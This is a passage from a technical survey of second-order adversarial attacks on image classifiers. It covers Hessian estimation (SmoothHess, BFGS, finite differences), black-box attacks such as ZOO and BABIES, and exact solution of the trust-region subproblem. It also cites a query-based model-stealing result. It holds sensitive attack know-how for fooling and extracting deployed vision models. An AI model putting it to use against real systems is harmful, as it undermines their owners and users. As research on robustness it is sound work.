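There is a simple remedy. Torop and colleagues report that reflecting the noise, so that every δᵢ comes with its opposite −δᵢ, can make the estimate converge faster per sample. Together, the two points contribute

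½ Σ⁻¹δᵢ [∇f(x + δᵢ) − ∇f(x − δᵢ)]ᵀ

which is exactly zero when f is linear. The bracket is a central difference of gradients. With reflection, then, SmoothHess averages gradient differences over many random directions, and the averaging smooths out the accident of which probe crosses which kink.

#### The sample bound

Torop and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough. Choose a tolerance τ and a failure probability γ, both between 0 and 1. If

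n ≥ (4/τ²)·(C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

then with probability at least 1 − γ the error Ĥ − ∇²f_Σ has a spectral norm of at most τ. The constants C and c depend on f and on Σ. (The theorem has two such pairs, for the positive and negative parts of the samples, and uses whichever requires more samples.)

A spectral-norm error of τ shifts each eigenvalue by at most τ. The attacker can therefore treat any eigenvalue of Ĥ below −τ as real negative curvature in the smoothed score.

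For a fixed noise scale σ, the required number of samples n grows in proportion to d/τ², but the constant factor depends on σ. In the linear example, the error is proportional to √(d/n)/σ, so if σ shrinks like 1/√d, n grows like d². The theorem covers piecewise-linear functions, but the proof uses that property only to bound the gradient, so the result should extend to softmax probabilities, whose gradients are also bounded.

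Memory sets a harder limit. Each outer product has d² entries, or 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, which take about 38 megabytes at four bytes each. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, each outer product takes about 90 gigabytes. Torop and colleagues suggest a power method that would estimate only the leading eigenvectors, and in their own attacks they keep only the largest eigenvalues before solving. An attacker could also store the n samples and compute Ĥv from the dot products δᵢᵀv and gᵢᵀv. This requires storing 2 × n × d numbers instead of d², so it saves memory only when n is below d/2.

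#### Choosing the noise scale

In high dimensions, almost all vectors drawn from N(0, σ²I) have a length close to σ√d. Setting σ = ε/√d therefore puts the samples near the surface of the attacker's ball. (The paper writes this rule in one passage as Σ = (ε/√d)I, but the matching covariance is (ε²/d)I.) For CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.25, σ is about 0.0045.

For their tests of model fit, Torop and colleagues tried this value, three quarters of it and half of it on held-out images. The noise levels they report choosing correspond to three quarters of the value in all 18 combinations of dataset, function and radius.

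For attacks, they dropped the rule and searched a wider range, reasoning that an attack depends on the extremes of f, not its average behaviour. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.4, the rule gives σ² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵. They included that value in the search but chose 4 × 10⁻⁴, which places the noisy points nearly three times as far away as the attack can reach. They based the choice on only 50 held-out images, so the exact setting means little, but the preference for wider smoothing is plausible.

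### Does the smoothed quadratic fit the network?

Torop and colleagues directly measured how well a quadratic fits the network. Around each test image, they built a quadratic from an estimated gradient and Hessian, with its value at the centre set to the network's output. They then computed its mean squared error over points spread uniformly through a ball of radius ε. On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 and 100 test images. The table gives the errors for the logit of the predicted class.

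| Local model | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess with smoothed gradient | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed gradient alone | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient alone | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations, even though the researchers tried more than a hundred values of β and only three of σ. The combinations also covered handwritten digits, clothing images and a neuron inside each network.

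Much of the improvement comes from smoothing the gradient, which needs no Hessian. At radius 0.25, smoothing the gradient cuts the error by a factor of 23, and adding the Hessian cuts it by a further factor of 13. At radius 1.0, the factors are about 10 and 4. A fair test of a second-order attack therefore has to compare it with a smoothed gradient, because smoothing alone could explain an improvement over the plain gradient.

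SmoothHess's lead over SoftPlus on the ResNet-18 could come from a few images with large errors, because at radius 0.5 both methods' errors have standard deviations above 0.1 across images, several times their means. On a much deeper ResNet-101 at radius 0.25, the errors are 0.00013 for SmoothHess, 0.00037 for the SoftPlus quadratic and 0.00053 for the smoothed gradient, and they vary less relative to the differences between methods.

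The test also samples random directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and to any particular eigenvector, but those are the directions an attack follows. A good average fit is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a good fit at the point the attack reaches.

### Estimating curvature from the attack's own steps

An iterative attack already computes a gradient at every step. Quasi-Newton methods build a Hessian estimate B from these gradients, so they need no extra ones to probe the curvature. Let s be the last step and y the change in the gradient over that step. The new estimate must satisfy the secant equation Bs = y, which makes it match the curvature just observed along s. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the methods differ in which one they choose.

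BFGS, the most widely used quasi-Newton method, makes the change

B_new = B + yyᵀ/(sᵀy) − (Bs)(Bs)ᵀ/(sᵀBs)

If B is positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero) and sᵀy > 0, then B_new is also positive definite, so the next search direction, −B⁻¹g, points downhill. The condition sᵀy > 0 means that the average curvature along the step was positive. On a non-convex function, BFGS ensures this by choosing the step length with the Wolfe conditions, which require the downhill slope to have flattened sufficiently by the end of the step. The drawback is that B never has a negative eigenvalue. Where the score bends downwards, BFGS either lengthens the step until the bend reverses or, in many implementations, skips the update.

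The symmetric rank-one update, a textbook alternative, has no such restriction:

B_new = B + rrᵀ/(rᵀs), where r = y − Bs

Suppose a score has Hessian diag(4, −4), and the attacker starts from the estimate B = I and takes a unit step s along the second coordinate. The gradient changes by y = (0, −4), so sᵀy = −4 and BFGS has to reject the pair. The rank-one update has r = (0, −5) and gives diag(1, −4), which has the correct negative eigenvalue. Another update, after a step along the first coordinate, recovers the full Hessian. Implementations skip the update when its denominator, rᵀs, is close to zero. Since B may be indefinite, −B⁻¹g may point uphill, so the attacker needs a solver that can handle an indefinite quadratic.

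*LP-BFGS Attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses BFGS with the full matrix, whereas the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues used the limited-memory version. To make the matrix fit in memory, it changes only a few pixel values. A full Hessian for a 256 × 256 colour image would take 144 gigabytes, but with 1,000 free values it has only a million entries. The attack picks these values by integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input. It then replaces each free pixel value with ½(tanh w + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and runs BFGS on the w variables. The matrix B therefore describes curvature with respect to w, not the pixel values.

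Their comparison nearly isolates the value of the curvature estimate. The C&W attack (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses the same change of variables as LP-BFGS but optimises with Adam, a first-order method. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 images, with the same pixels, loss weight and 200 iterations. With the same kind of margin loss and 20 free pixel values, LP-BFGS was slightly ahead on three of the four networks. On a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 59.6% of images, against 55.5% for C&W. Its advantage disappeared as the number of free values grew. On a ResNet-34 for ImageNet with 1,000 free values, LP-BFGS succeeded on 83.9% of images and C&W on 96.2%. LP-BFGS also made larger changes, with an average Euclidean length of 2.69, against 1.86 for C&W.

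Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage on ImageNet, which comes mostly from a version that uses the cross-entropy loss. With 1,000 values, this version succeeded on 97.6% of images, but its changes had an average length of 12.75, nearly seven times that of C&W, and it took about four times as long. The results don't show that the BFGS matrix helped.

One possible reason for the decline with more pixels is that each BFGS update changes B by a matrix of rank at most two, so after 200 iterations in 1,000 dimensions, B still has its starting curvature in at least 600 of them.

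### Attackers who see only outputs

Without gradients, the attacker has to infer curvature from differences of differences. Along coordinate i, with eᵢ the unit vector for that coordinate,

Hᵢᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − heᵢ)] / h²

The Hessian's diagonal takes two queries per coordinate, plus a single query at x. Each of the d(d − 1)/2 off-diagonal entries takes four more, one for each combination of signs in x ± heᵢ ± heⱼ. The total is 2d² + 1 queries.

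Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used this scheme to steal part of a model. They assumed the attacker can feed chosen inputs to one internal block of a vision transformer and read its raw output vector. With d = 64, a full set of differences took 8,193 queries, and the same queries gave the Hessian of every output. From 16 combinations of these Hessians, they recovered the directions of the block's hidden weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91.

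Using the scheme to attack a CIFAR-10 image would take almost 18.9 million queries for a single Hessian. Dividing by h² also magnifies any error in the outputs. If the model rounds its outputs to four decimal places and h = 0.01, rounding alone can shift a diagonal entry by as much as 2. Rounding and added noise are still weak defences because the attacker can choose a larger h. When Hasan and Vassilev used a larger h, the average similarity recovered to 0.92 under rounding and 0.91 under noise.

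If the attacker sees only the predicted label, even the gradient is hard to estimate. Attacks such as the one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* search for the signs of the gradient's entries instead of estimating curvature.

#### One pixel at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made curvature affordable in *ZOO*, a black-box attack that changes one coordinate, or a small batch of coordinates, at a time. Two queries on either side of the current value give an estimated slope ĝᵢ, and with the score at the current point they also give an estimated second derivative ĥᵢ. The Newton version of the attack changes coordinate i by

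- −ηĝᵢ/ĥᵢ if ĥᵢ is positive,
- −ηĝᵢ if ĥᵢ is zero or negative,

where η is a step size. Dividing by a negative ĥᵢ would reverse the step and send the attack uphill, so the rule falls back on the gradient. It avoids the wrong direction but makes no use of the negative curvature, which would justify a longer step.

The attack also uses only the diagonal of H, so it can miss negative curvature. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Both diagonal entries are positive, but the score curves downwards along the direction (1, −1).

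Chen and colleagues compared the Newton version with one that feeds the same slope estimates to Adam. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the success rates were similar, but the Newton version generally needed slightly larger changes and more time. Using the diagonal curvature gave no clear benefit over Adam, which already adapts its step size for each coordinate using past gradients.

#### Parabolas on a sphere

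*Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses* (Tran, Lu and Zhang, 2022) presents BABIES, a black-box attack that fits a parabola along one random direction at a time without extra queries. It takes its directions from the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. A low-frequency pattern changes every pixel a little.

They chose these directions because of the kinks. For a simplified network with one convolution, a ReLU and max-pooling, they show that changing a single pixel can make the slope jump a lot, while adding a low-frequency wave of the same norm can make it jump only a little. They then sampled 5,000 line segments around 50 images for each of four classifiers. Parabolas matched the score closely along the wave directions and much less closely along single pixels. The experiment is better evidence than the derivation, which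 covers only one small patch of the input. A wave changes all patches at once, so the jumps are smaller but also more numerous.

Once the attack has reached the limit ε, it stays on the surface of the ball. From the current point it queries the score f, here the probability of the original class, at arc length s on either side along a great circle. Call the three values f₋, f₀ and f₊. If f₋ or f₊ is below f₀, the attack moves to the lower of them. Otherwise the middle point is the lowest, and the parabola through all three has its minimum at

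t = (s/2)·(f₋ − f₊) / (f₊ − 2f₀ + f₋)

with an estimated score of f₀ − (f₋ − f₊)² / [8(f₊ − 2f₀ + f₋)]. The attack moves there without checking the score. (The paper prints both formulas with the opposite sign, which would send the attack towards the worse side.) For example, values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 give t = −s/6 and an estimated score of 0.596. The gain is small, but it takes no queries and gives the attack a new starting point.

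This rule handles negative curvature better than the one in ZOO. If the score bends downwards across the three points, f₋ + f₊ is less than 2f₀, so at least one of the outer points is below the middle one and the attack takes the full step. The attack uses the parabola only where the score bends upwards along the curve.

However, how the score bends along the curve depends on the gradient g as well as on H. On a sphere of radius ε, the second derivative along a great circle with unit direction v is vᵀHv − gᵀn/ε, where n is the outward unit normal. If the score would keep falling beyond the sphere, gᵀn is negative, so the last term adds upward bend. A point can therefore be a minimum on the sphere even though H has negative curvature in a direction tangent to it.

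In targeted attacks on ImageNet, BABIES needed 39% fewer queries than the next-best method on an Inception v3 network and 13% fewer on a ResNet-50. In untargeted attacks, it performed about as well as Square Attack, a random search that uses no curvature. Its lead was larger on ImageNet networks adversarially trained against Euclidean attacks, where its success rate was 18% to 29% higher than the next method's in three of four tests. Tran and colleagues suggest that the scores of such networks are closer to parabolas. Against Google's commercial image-labelling service, the attack succeeded on 82% of 50 images, averaging 205 queries per success.

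Unlike ZOO, BABIES has no gradient-only variant, because it does not estimate a gradient. The most similar method in the comparison is SimBA-DCT, which also tries low-frequency directions but does not fit a parabola. BABIES beat SimBA-DCT in most tests, but it also takes much larger steps and searches on the sphere, and either of these could explain the difference. The main experiments do not test BABIES without the parabola, so they do not show how much the curvature estimate contributes.

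## How is an indefinite quadratic minimised inside a Euclidean ball?

Once the attacker has a gradient g and a symmetric Hessian H, exact or estimated, the remaining task is to

minimise m(δ) = gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

This problem is called the trust-region subproblem, after trust-region methods, which minimise a complicated function by repeatedly minimising a quadratic model of it inside a ball where the model seems reliable. Those methods adjust the ball's radius as they go, whereas here the threat model fixes the radius at ε.

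An indefinite quadratic can be minimised exactly inside a Euclidean ball, even though its negative eigenvalues make the problem non-convex. A simple test distinguishes the global minimum from a merely local one, and an algorithm based on it usually needs only a few matrix factorisations.

### Recognising the global minimum

Moré and Sorensen (1983), in *Computing a Trust Region Step*, start from the following conditions. A change δ inside the ball is a global minimiser exactly when some number λ satisfies all four:

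- (H + λI)δ = −g
- λ ≥ 0
- H + λI is PSD
- λ(ε − ‖δ‖) = 0

Adding λI raises every eigenvalue of H by λ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The first condition means that the downhill direction at δ, −(g + Hδ), equals λδ. It points straight out of the ball, so the attacker can't lower m by moving along the surface. The last condition makes λ zero unless the attacker uses the whole allowance.

To see that the conditions suffice, take any other change w. Substituting g = −(H + λI)δ into m and collecting terms gives

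m(w) − m(δ) = ½(w − δ)ᵀ(H + λI)(w − δ) + ½λ(‖δ‖² − ‖w‖²)

The first term on the right is never negative, because H + λI is PSD. If λ = 0, the second term vanishes. If λ > 0, then ‖δ‖ = ε and no w in the ball is longer than δ, so the second term isn't negative either. So no w in the ball gives a lower value than δ. If all the eigenvalues of H + λI are positive, the first term is positive for every w other than δ, so the solution is unique.

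If H has a negative eigenvalue, every minimiser lies on the surface of the ball. Suppose δ lies strictly inside the ball and v is a direction with vᵀHv < 0. Moving a small distance t from δ along v changes m by a slope term and a curvature term, and moving the same distance along −v reverses only the slope term. The average of the two new values is m(δ) + ½t²vᵀHv, which is less than m(δ), so at least one of the moves lowers m. The optimality conditions also imply this result. If the smallest eigenvalue μ₁ is negative, then λ must be at least −μ₁, which is positive, so ‖δ‖ = ε.

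The PSD condition rules out inferior local minima. The earlier example with g = (−1, −1), H = diag(4, −4) and ε = 1 had its global minimum near (0.11, 0.99) and a worse local minimum near (0.14, −0.99). Both points satisfy the other three conditions, the first with λ ≈ 5.01 and the second with λ ≈ 2.99. But the second point fails the PSD condition because H + λI has an eigenvalue of about −1.01 there.

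### The secular equation

The conditions reduce a search over d variables to a search over one. Let v₁, …, v_d be the unit eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≤ … ≤ μ_d, and let cᵢ = vᵢᵀg be the slope along vᵢ. For any λ above −μ₁, the first condition has the solution

δ(λ) = −Σᵢ cᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) · vᵢ

When the solution lies on the surface, its length must be ε, which gives the secular equation:

Σᵢ cᵢ²/(μᵢ + λ)² = ε²

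Every term on the left shrinks as λ grows, and the sum tends to zero. If c₁ isn't zero, the sum also tends to infinity as λ falls towards −μ₁, so there is exactly one root above −μ₁. When μ₁ is negative, this root satisfies all the conditions, so δ(λ) is the global minimiser.

Take g = (0.6, 5.6), H = diag(−2, 4) and ε = 1. The secular equation is

0.36/(λ − 2)² + 31.36/(λ + 4)² = 1

At λ = 3, the two terms are 0.36 and 0.64. The solution is therefore δ = (−0.6, −0.8), and m = −3.92.

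The full gradient step, −g/‖g‖ ≈ (−0.11, −0.99), gives −3.67. It moves almost entirely along the steep second coordinate, even though curvature there reduces the attacker's gain.

Newton's method does worse. The Newton point −H⁻¹g = (0.3, −1.4) is where the gradient of the model vanishes, but for an indefinite H that point is a saddle. Along the first coordinate, the slope is 0.6, so the attacker should move in the negative direction, where the negative curvature makes the model decrease faster as the step grows. Newton's method divides by the curvature of −2, which makes the step positive instead. Scaled back to length 1, the Newton step gives a model value of −3.48.

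### Solving for λ

A standard way to find a root is Newton's method, this time applied to a single number. Applying it directly to ‖δ(λ)‖ = ε works badly, because the length shoots up near −μ₁. Moré and Sorensen instead solve

1/ε − 1/‖δ(λ)‖ = 0

Taking the reciprocal makes the curve nearly straight. If the gradient lies along a single eigenvector, 1/‖δ(λ)‖ is exactly linear in λ, and one Newton step finds the root. An iteration has four steps:

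1. Compute the Cholesky factorisation H + λI = RᵀR, where R is upper triangular. It exists when all the eigenvalues of H + λI are positive.
2. Solve RᵀRp = −g, so that p = δ(λ).
3. Solve Rᵀu = p.
4. Replace λ with λ + (‖p‖²/‖u‖²)·(‖p‖ − ε)/ε.

The attacker raises λ if p is too long and lowers it if p is too short, and never has to compute an eigenvector.

In the example, starting from λ = ‖g‖/ε ≈ 5.63, the iteration gives 2.24, 2.69, 2.94, 2.998 and 3.000. This pattern is typical because the function whose root we want is convex and decreasing. A Newton step from above the root therefore lands at or below it, and later values increase towards the root.

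The first step can land below −μ₁, where H + λI has a negative eigenvalue and the formula is no longer valid. Moré and Sorensen therefore keep an interval that must contain the correct λ. On the surface of the ball, ‖(H + λI)δ‖ = ‖g‖ and ‖δ‖ = ε, so λ can't differ from ‖g‖/ε by more than the norm of H. No diagonal entry of H is smaller than μ₁, so the negative of any diagonal entry is a lower bound on −μ₁, and therefore on λ. In the example, these bounds put λ between 2 and 9.63.

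Each trial narrows the interval. If a Newton step falls at or below the current lower bound on −μ₁, the algorithm usually tries the geometric mean of the interval's ends instead. A failed factorisation yields a direction along which H + λI has no positive curvature, which the algorithm uses to raise the lower bound.

A factorisation takes about d³/3 arithmetic operations. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 10 billion, which a current processor can do in under a second. *A New Matrix-Free Algorithm for the Large-Scale Trust-Region Subproblem* recommends the Moré–Sorensen algorithm whenever factorisations are feasible. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the count is about 10¹⁵, so inputs this large need other solvers.

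The same algorithm works when the attacker can change some pixels more than others, such as those in textured areas, where changes are harder to see. If the constraint is ‖Dδ‖₂ ≤ ε for an invertible matrix D, substituting w = Dδ turns the ellipsoid into a ball. The gradient becomes D⁻ᵀg and the Hessian D⁻ᵀHD⁻¹.

### The hard case

The secular equation had a root because c₁, the slope along the most negative curvature, wasn't zero. If c₁ = 0, the term that tends to infinity is missing, and δ(λ) may be too short for every λ above −μ₁, which is called the hard case.

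Keep H = diag(−2, 4) and ε = 1, but let g = (0, 3). For λ above 2, δ(λ) = (0, −3/(λ + 4)), which is never longer than 0.5. The solution has λ = 2 exactly. Then H + λI = diag(0, 6), and the first condition fixes the second coordinate at −0.5 but leaves the first one free. The attacker uses the freedom to reach the surface:

δ = (±√0.75, −0.5) ≈ (±0.866, −0.5), with m = −1.75

The best step along the gradient reaches only (0, −0.75), where m = −1.125. That point is also the Newton point and a saddle of m. Gradient descent on the model from δ = 0 converges to this saddle because the first coordinate of the gradient stays zero.

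A zero slope along v₁ doesn't always produce the hard case. With g = (0, 9), the secular equation has the root λ = 5 and the solution is (0, −1), the plain gradient step. The slope along the second coordinate is so steep that using any of the step length to move along v₁, the direction of negative curvature, would give a higher value of the quadratic. For this H and ε, the hard case occurs only if the second component of g is smaller than 6 in absolute value.

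Suppose an attack maximises the cross-entropy loss and two wrong classes are equally likely. The loss has zero slope but curves upwards along a direction that raises one of their logits, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, so the score has negative curvature along it. If no direction has more negative curvature and the gradient is small enough, the attacker faces the hard case, and the two solutions push the image towards different wrong classes. Both solutions have the same value under the quadratic model, but the attacker can choose between them by evaluating the network's score at both points, which takes two forward passes.

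An estimated gradient almost never has exactly zero slope along v₁, but a very small slope causes nearly the same numerical trouble. With g = (0.001, 3), the root is about 2.001, and H + λI is so close to singular that small errors in λ change the step a lot.

Moré and Sorensen get round this without locating −μ₁ precisely. Take any λ above −μ₁ for which p = δ(λ) is too short. Find a unit vector z along which H + λI has very little curvature, and add a multiple τz so that p + τz has length ε. Then

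m(p + τz) − m* ≤ ½τ² zᵀ(H + λI)z

where m* is the true minimum. The right-hand side is small when λ is close to −μ₁ and z is close to v₁. A cheap calculation with the triangular factor R supplies a suitable z.

In the hard example, the trial value λ = 2.1 gives p = (0, −0.492). With z = (1, 0), the extended point is (0.871, −0.492). The bound guarantees that the quadratic's value there is within 0.038 of the minimum, and it is actually within 0.0003.

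The bound also makes a good stopping test for ordinary problems. In the experiments below, Moré and Sorensen stopped when the length of p was within 10% of the limit, or when the bound put the extended point within 19% of the best possible value. On the first worked example, with z = (1, 0), the second condition accepts the point (−0.81, −0.58) after one factorisation. Its value of −3.73 is 5% short of the optimum.

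With these tolerances, 2,580 subproblems from a set of standard optimisation tests took 1.63 iterations on average and never more than 10. Moré and Sorensen also generated random problems with 10 to 100 variables. The average number of iterations for each size ranged from 2.0 to 4.0 in the general case, 1.6 to 3.2 in potentially hard cases and 1.6 to 3.6 when g = 0. These averages are rough because there were only five problems of each kind and size, but there is no sign that the hard case takes longer once the algorithm allows for it.

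The first test accepts steps up to 10% longer than ε. This is harmless inside a trust-region method but violates the threat model, so an attacker has to shorten the step or tighten the tolerance.

### The semidefinite programme

For SmoothHess, Torop and colleagues instead convert the subproblem into a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem whose unknowns include a matrix that must be PSD.

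The conversion relies on the identity δᵀHδ = tr(Hδδᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The model is therefore linear in δ and the matrix δδᵀ together, and all the difficulty lies in the link between the two. The programme replaces them with a free vector a and a free symmetric matrix X, and requires only that X − aaᵀ is PSD:

minimise gᵀa + ½tr(HX) subject to tr(X) ≤ ε² and X − aaᵀ PSD

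In practice, solvers take the second constraint in an equivalent form, which requires the block matrix with rows (1, aᵀ) and (a, X) to be PSD. The objective is linear and the feasible set is convex, so every local minimum is global.

Every δ in the ball gives a permitted pair, a = δ and X = δδᵀ, so the programme's optimum can't be higher than the true minimum. It might be lower, because the programme also permits pairs that don't come from a single δ. These extra pairs describe an attacker who draws δ at random, with mean a and with X as the average of δδᵀ. Since tr(X) is then the average squared length of δ, the programme finds the best random attack that only has to respect the length limit on average. The two problems have the same optimum if randomness gives the attacker no advantage.

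#### Why the two optima agree

Torop and colleagues justify the step by Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy the constraint strictly, as δ = 0 does here. Slater's condition isn't enough by itself for a non-convex problem, so the justification also requires the S-lemma, a theorem about two quadratic functions that Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971 for use in control theory. Pólik and Terlaky give three proofs in *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (2007).

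Let F and G be quadratic functions, convex or not, and let G be negative at some point. By the S-lemma, if no δ has both F(δ) < 0 and G(δ) ≤ 0, then there is a λ ≥ 0 such that F(δ) + λG(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ.

For the attack, take F(δ) = m(δ) − m* and G(δ) = ½(‖δ‖² − ε²). No point in the ball has a value below m*, so the lemma supplies a λ ≥ 0 with

m(δ) + ½λ(‖δ‖² − ε²) ≥ m* for every δ, inside the ball or outside

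This is strong duality, which means that a penalty λ on squared length can replace the hard limit without lowering the optimum. It also proves that the four conditions are necessary. The left-hand side is a quadratic that never falls below m*, so its Hessian H + λI must be PSD. At a minimiser δ*, the left-hand side equals m* plus a term that can't be positive, so that term must be zero, which is the last condition. δ* therefore minimises the left-hand side, so the gradient there is zero, which is the first condition.

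For each λ above −μ₁, minimising the left-hand side over all δ gives a lower bound on m*:

D(λ) = −½[gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g + λε²]

The slope of D is ½(‖δ(λ)‖² − ε²), so outside the hard case D is highest where the secular equation holds. In the first worked example, D(3) = −½(0.36 + 4.48 + 3) = −3.92, which equals the value of the attack.

One of the proofs in Pólik and Terlaky also shows how to turn a random attack into a definite one. Write the block matrix as a sum of terms qqᵀ, where each q = (τ, w) has a number τ followed by a vector w. Call ‖w‖² − ε²τ² the excess of q. When the excess isn't positive, w/τ lies in the ball. If q₁ has a positive excess and q₂ a negative one, replace them with

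(q₁ + αq₂)/√(1 + α²) and (q₂ − αq₁)/√(1 + α²)

Every α leaves the sum of the terms unchanged, and some α makes the excess of the first vector zero. Repeating the step removes every positive excess. The random attack is then a mixture of changes that all lie in the ball, and at least one of them is as good as the average.

This matters in the hard case, such as g = (0, 3), where the programme has many optimal solutions because any mixture of the two best attacks is as good as either one. Interior-point solvers tend to return the middle of the optimal set, which here is a = (0, −0.5) with X = diag(0.75, 0.25). An attacker who uses this a directly gets m = −1, which is worse than the best gradient step. The block matrix splits into q₁ = (0, 0.866, 0) and q₂ = (1, 0, −0.5), with excesses of 0.75 and −0.75. Taking α = 1 or α = −1 then recovers the two best attacks, (0.866, −0.5) and (−0.866, −0.5).

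#### What breaks it, and what it costs

The S-lemma covers one quadratic constraint. Its equivalence can fail with more constraints, and Pólik and Terlaky give counterexamples with two and with three. Jeyakumar and Li note in *Trust–Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) that linear constraints can also make it fail.

Image attacks have linear constraints, because every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Consider a single pixel with value 0.5, so δ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and let m(δ) = −δ² with ε = 1. The true minimum is −0.25. The semidefinite programme with the added constraints −0.5 ≤ a ≤ 0.5 gives −1, by mixing δ = 1 and δ = −1 in equal shares. The mean of that mixture is 0, which is a valid change, but δ = 1 and δ = −1 are both invalid. Solving the ball problem exactly and then clipping the pixels to the valid range may therefore produce a change that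 is no longer optimal.

Solving the programme also takes a lot of computation, because X has about 4.7 million distinct entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Torop and colleagues therefore first restrict the problem to the leading eigenvectors of H. H is diagonal in those coordinates, so evaluating the secular equation takes one division per eigenvector. Outside the hard case, finding the equation's root gives the same attack as the programme with far less computation.

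### Shortcuts

Many optimisation methods avoid the subproblem by replacing H with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalue, or by penalising long steps. The table compares them on the first example, g = (0.6, 5.6) and ε = 1, and on a variant in which the negative eigenvalue is −20 instead of −2. "Scaled" means the method's step is stretched or shrunk to length 1.

| Method | Step when μ₁ = −2 | m when μ₁ = −2 | m when μ₁ = −20 |
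|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | (−0.60, −0.80) | −3.92 | −11.24 |
| Fixed shift, smallest eigenvalue raised to 2, scaled | (−0.39, −0.92) | −3.85 | −9.67 |
| Cubic regularisation, ρ = 12, scaled | (−0.36, −0.93) | −3.83 | −10.93 |
| Negative eigenvalue clipped to zero | (−0.32, −0.95) | −3.80 | −4.70 |
| Absolute values, scaled | (−0.21, −0.98) | −3.73 | −3.62 |
| Full gradient step | (−0.11, −0.99) | −3.67 | −3.77 |
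| Newton step, scaled | (0.21, −0.98) | −3.48 | −3.59 |

**Shifting** adds a fixed amount to every eigenvalue. The exact solution also shifts every eigenvalue equally, but by an amount that depends on g and ε. A fixed shift doesn't depend on either, so it can be too small or too large. In the first example, a shift of 2.1 barely makes the matrix positive definite, and almost the whole step follows the direction of negative curvature, which gives only −2.37. A very large shift makes the original curvature negligible, so the step follows the gradient direction. CASO's penalty, which raises the smallest eigenvalue to 20, would give −3.69 here.

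**Clipping** sets negative eigenvalues to zero. Solving the clipped problem inside the ball still moves the step in the right direction along v₁, because the gradient is unchanged. But clipping discards the size of the negative curvature, so the step is the same whether μ₁ is −2 or −20. The ball constraint has to be part of the problem, because an unconstrained Newton step would divide by the zeroed eigenvalues.

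Saddle-free Newton, a method for training neural networks, uses **absolute values**, replacing each μᵢ with |μᵢ|. The step no longer goes the wrong way, but it treats downward curvature as upward curvature of the same size. The more the attacker could gain by moving along v₁, the less the step moves along it, and at μ₁ = −20 the result is worse than a plain gradient step. Caution along strongly curved directions can help in training, but an attacker with a fixed allowance has less reason for it.

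**Cubic regularisation** leaves H as it is and minimises m(δ) + (ρ/6)‖δ‖³ with no limit on length. If the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, this sum is an upper bound on the change in the score, so any step that makes the sum negative lowers the score. No finite ρ meets this condition across the kinks of a ReLU network. The minimiser satisfies the same equation as before, (H + λI)δ = −g with H + λI PSD, but with λ = ρ‖δ‖/2. In the first example, ρ = 6 reproduces the exact solution. With ρ = 3, the step is too long, and scaling it back to length ε gives −3.64, slightly worse than the gradient step. An attacker who adjusts ρ until the step has length ε is in effect solving the secular equation.

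The methods differ more in the hard case, where the slope along v₁ is zero. Shifting and taking absolute values both multiply that slope by a finite number, so the step has no component along v₁. Clipping makes the model flat along v₁, so moving in that direction doesn't lower it. Cubic regularisation can still use the negative curvature if ρ isn't too large. For g = (0, 3), ρ = 4 gives the same two solutions as the ball constraint.

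How much an attacker loses by using a shortcut depends on how far negative curvature and slope can each lower the model. Curvature can lower it by at most ½|μ₁|ε², and slope by at most ε‖g‖. These bounds are 1 and 5.6 in the first example, where all the shortcuts come within 5% of the optimum. They are 10 and 5.6 in the variant, where clipping and absolute values lose more than half of the optimal decrease. For test images on the small CIFAR-10 network in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, the eigenvalue and gradient length given earlier correspond to bounds of about 25 for curvature and 10 for slope at ε = 0.5. This case resembles the variant only if the most curved direction differs from the gradient, and the two barely differ for confident predictions with many classes.

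## How is the problem solved when the input has thousands of dimensions?

A full Hessian has 784² = 614,656 entries for an MNIST digit and 3,072² = 9,437,184 for a CIFAR-10 image. In their appendix, Torop and colleagues give about 6 million and 100 million, roughly ten times too many. Matrices of the correct size fit easily in memory, so an attacker can still use the Moré–Sorensen algorithm. The attacker needs another solver when the image is larger, or when they can compute products Hv but not H itself. Torop and colleagues shrink the problem for a different reason, to make their semidefinite programme manageable.

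### Keeping the largest eigenvalues

Their method sorts the eigenvalues of H by absolute value and keeps the smallest number k whose absolute values add up to at least a share T of the total. They set T to 0.98 for MNIST and for FMNIST, the dataset of clothing images, and to 0.8 for CIFAR-10. Let the columns of Q be the k eigenvectors kept, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. The attack sets δ = Qy and solves

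minimise (Qᵀg)ᵀy + ½yᵀΛy subject to ‖y‖₂ ≤ ε

Torop and colleagues call this approximately equivalent to the problem with a truncated Hessian and the full gradient. The two can differ greatly, because a step of the form Qy can't use any part of the gradient outside the span of the eigenvectors.

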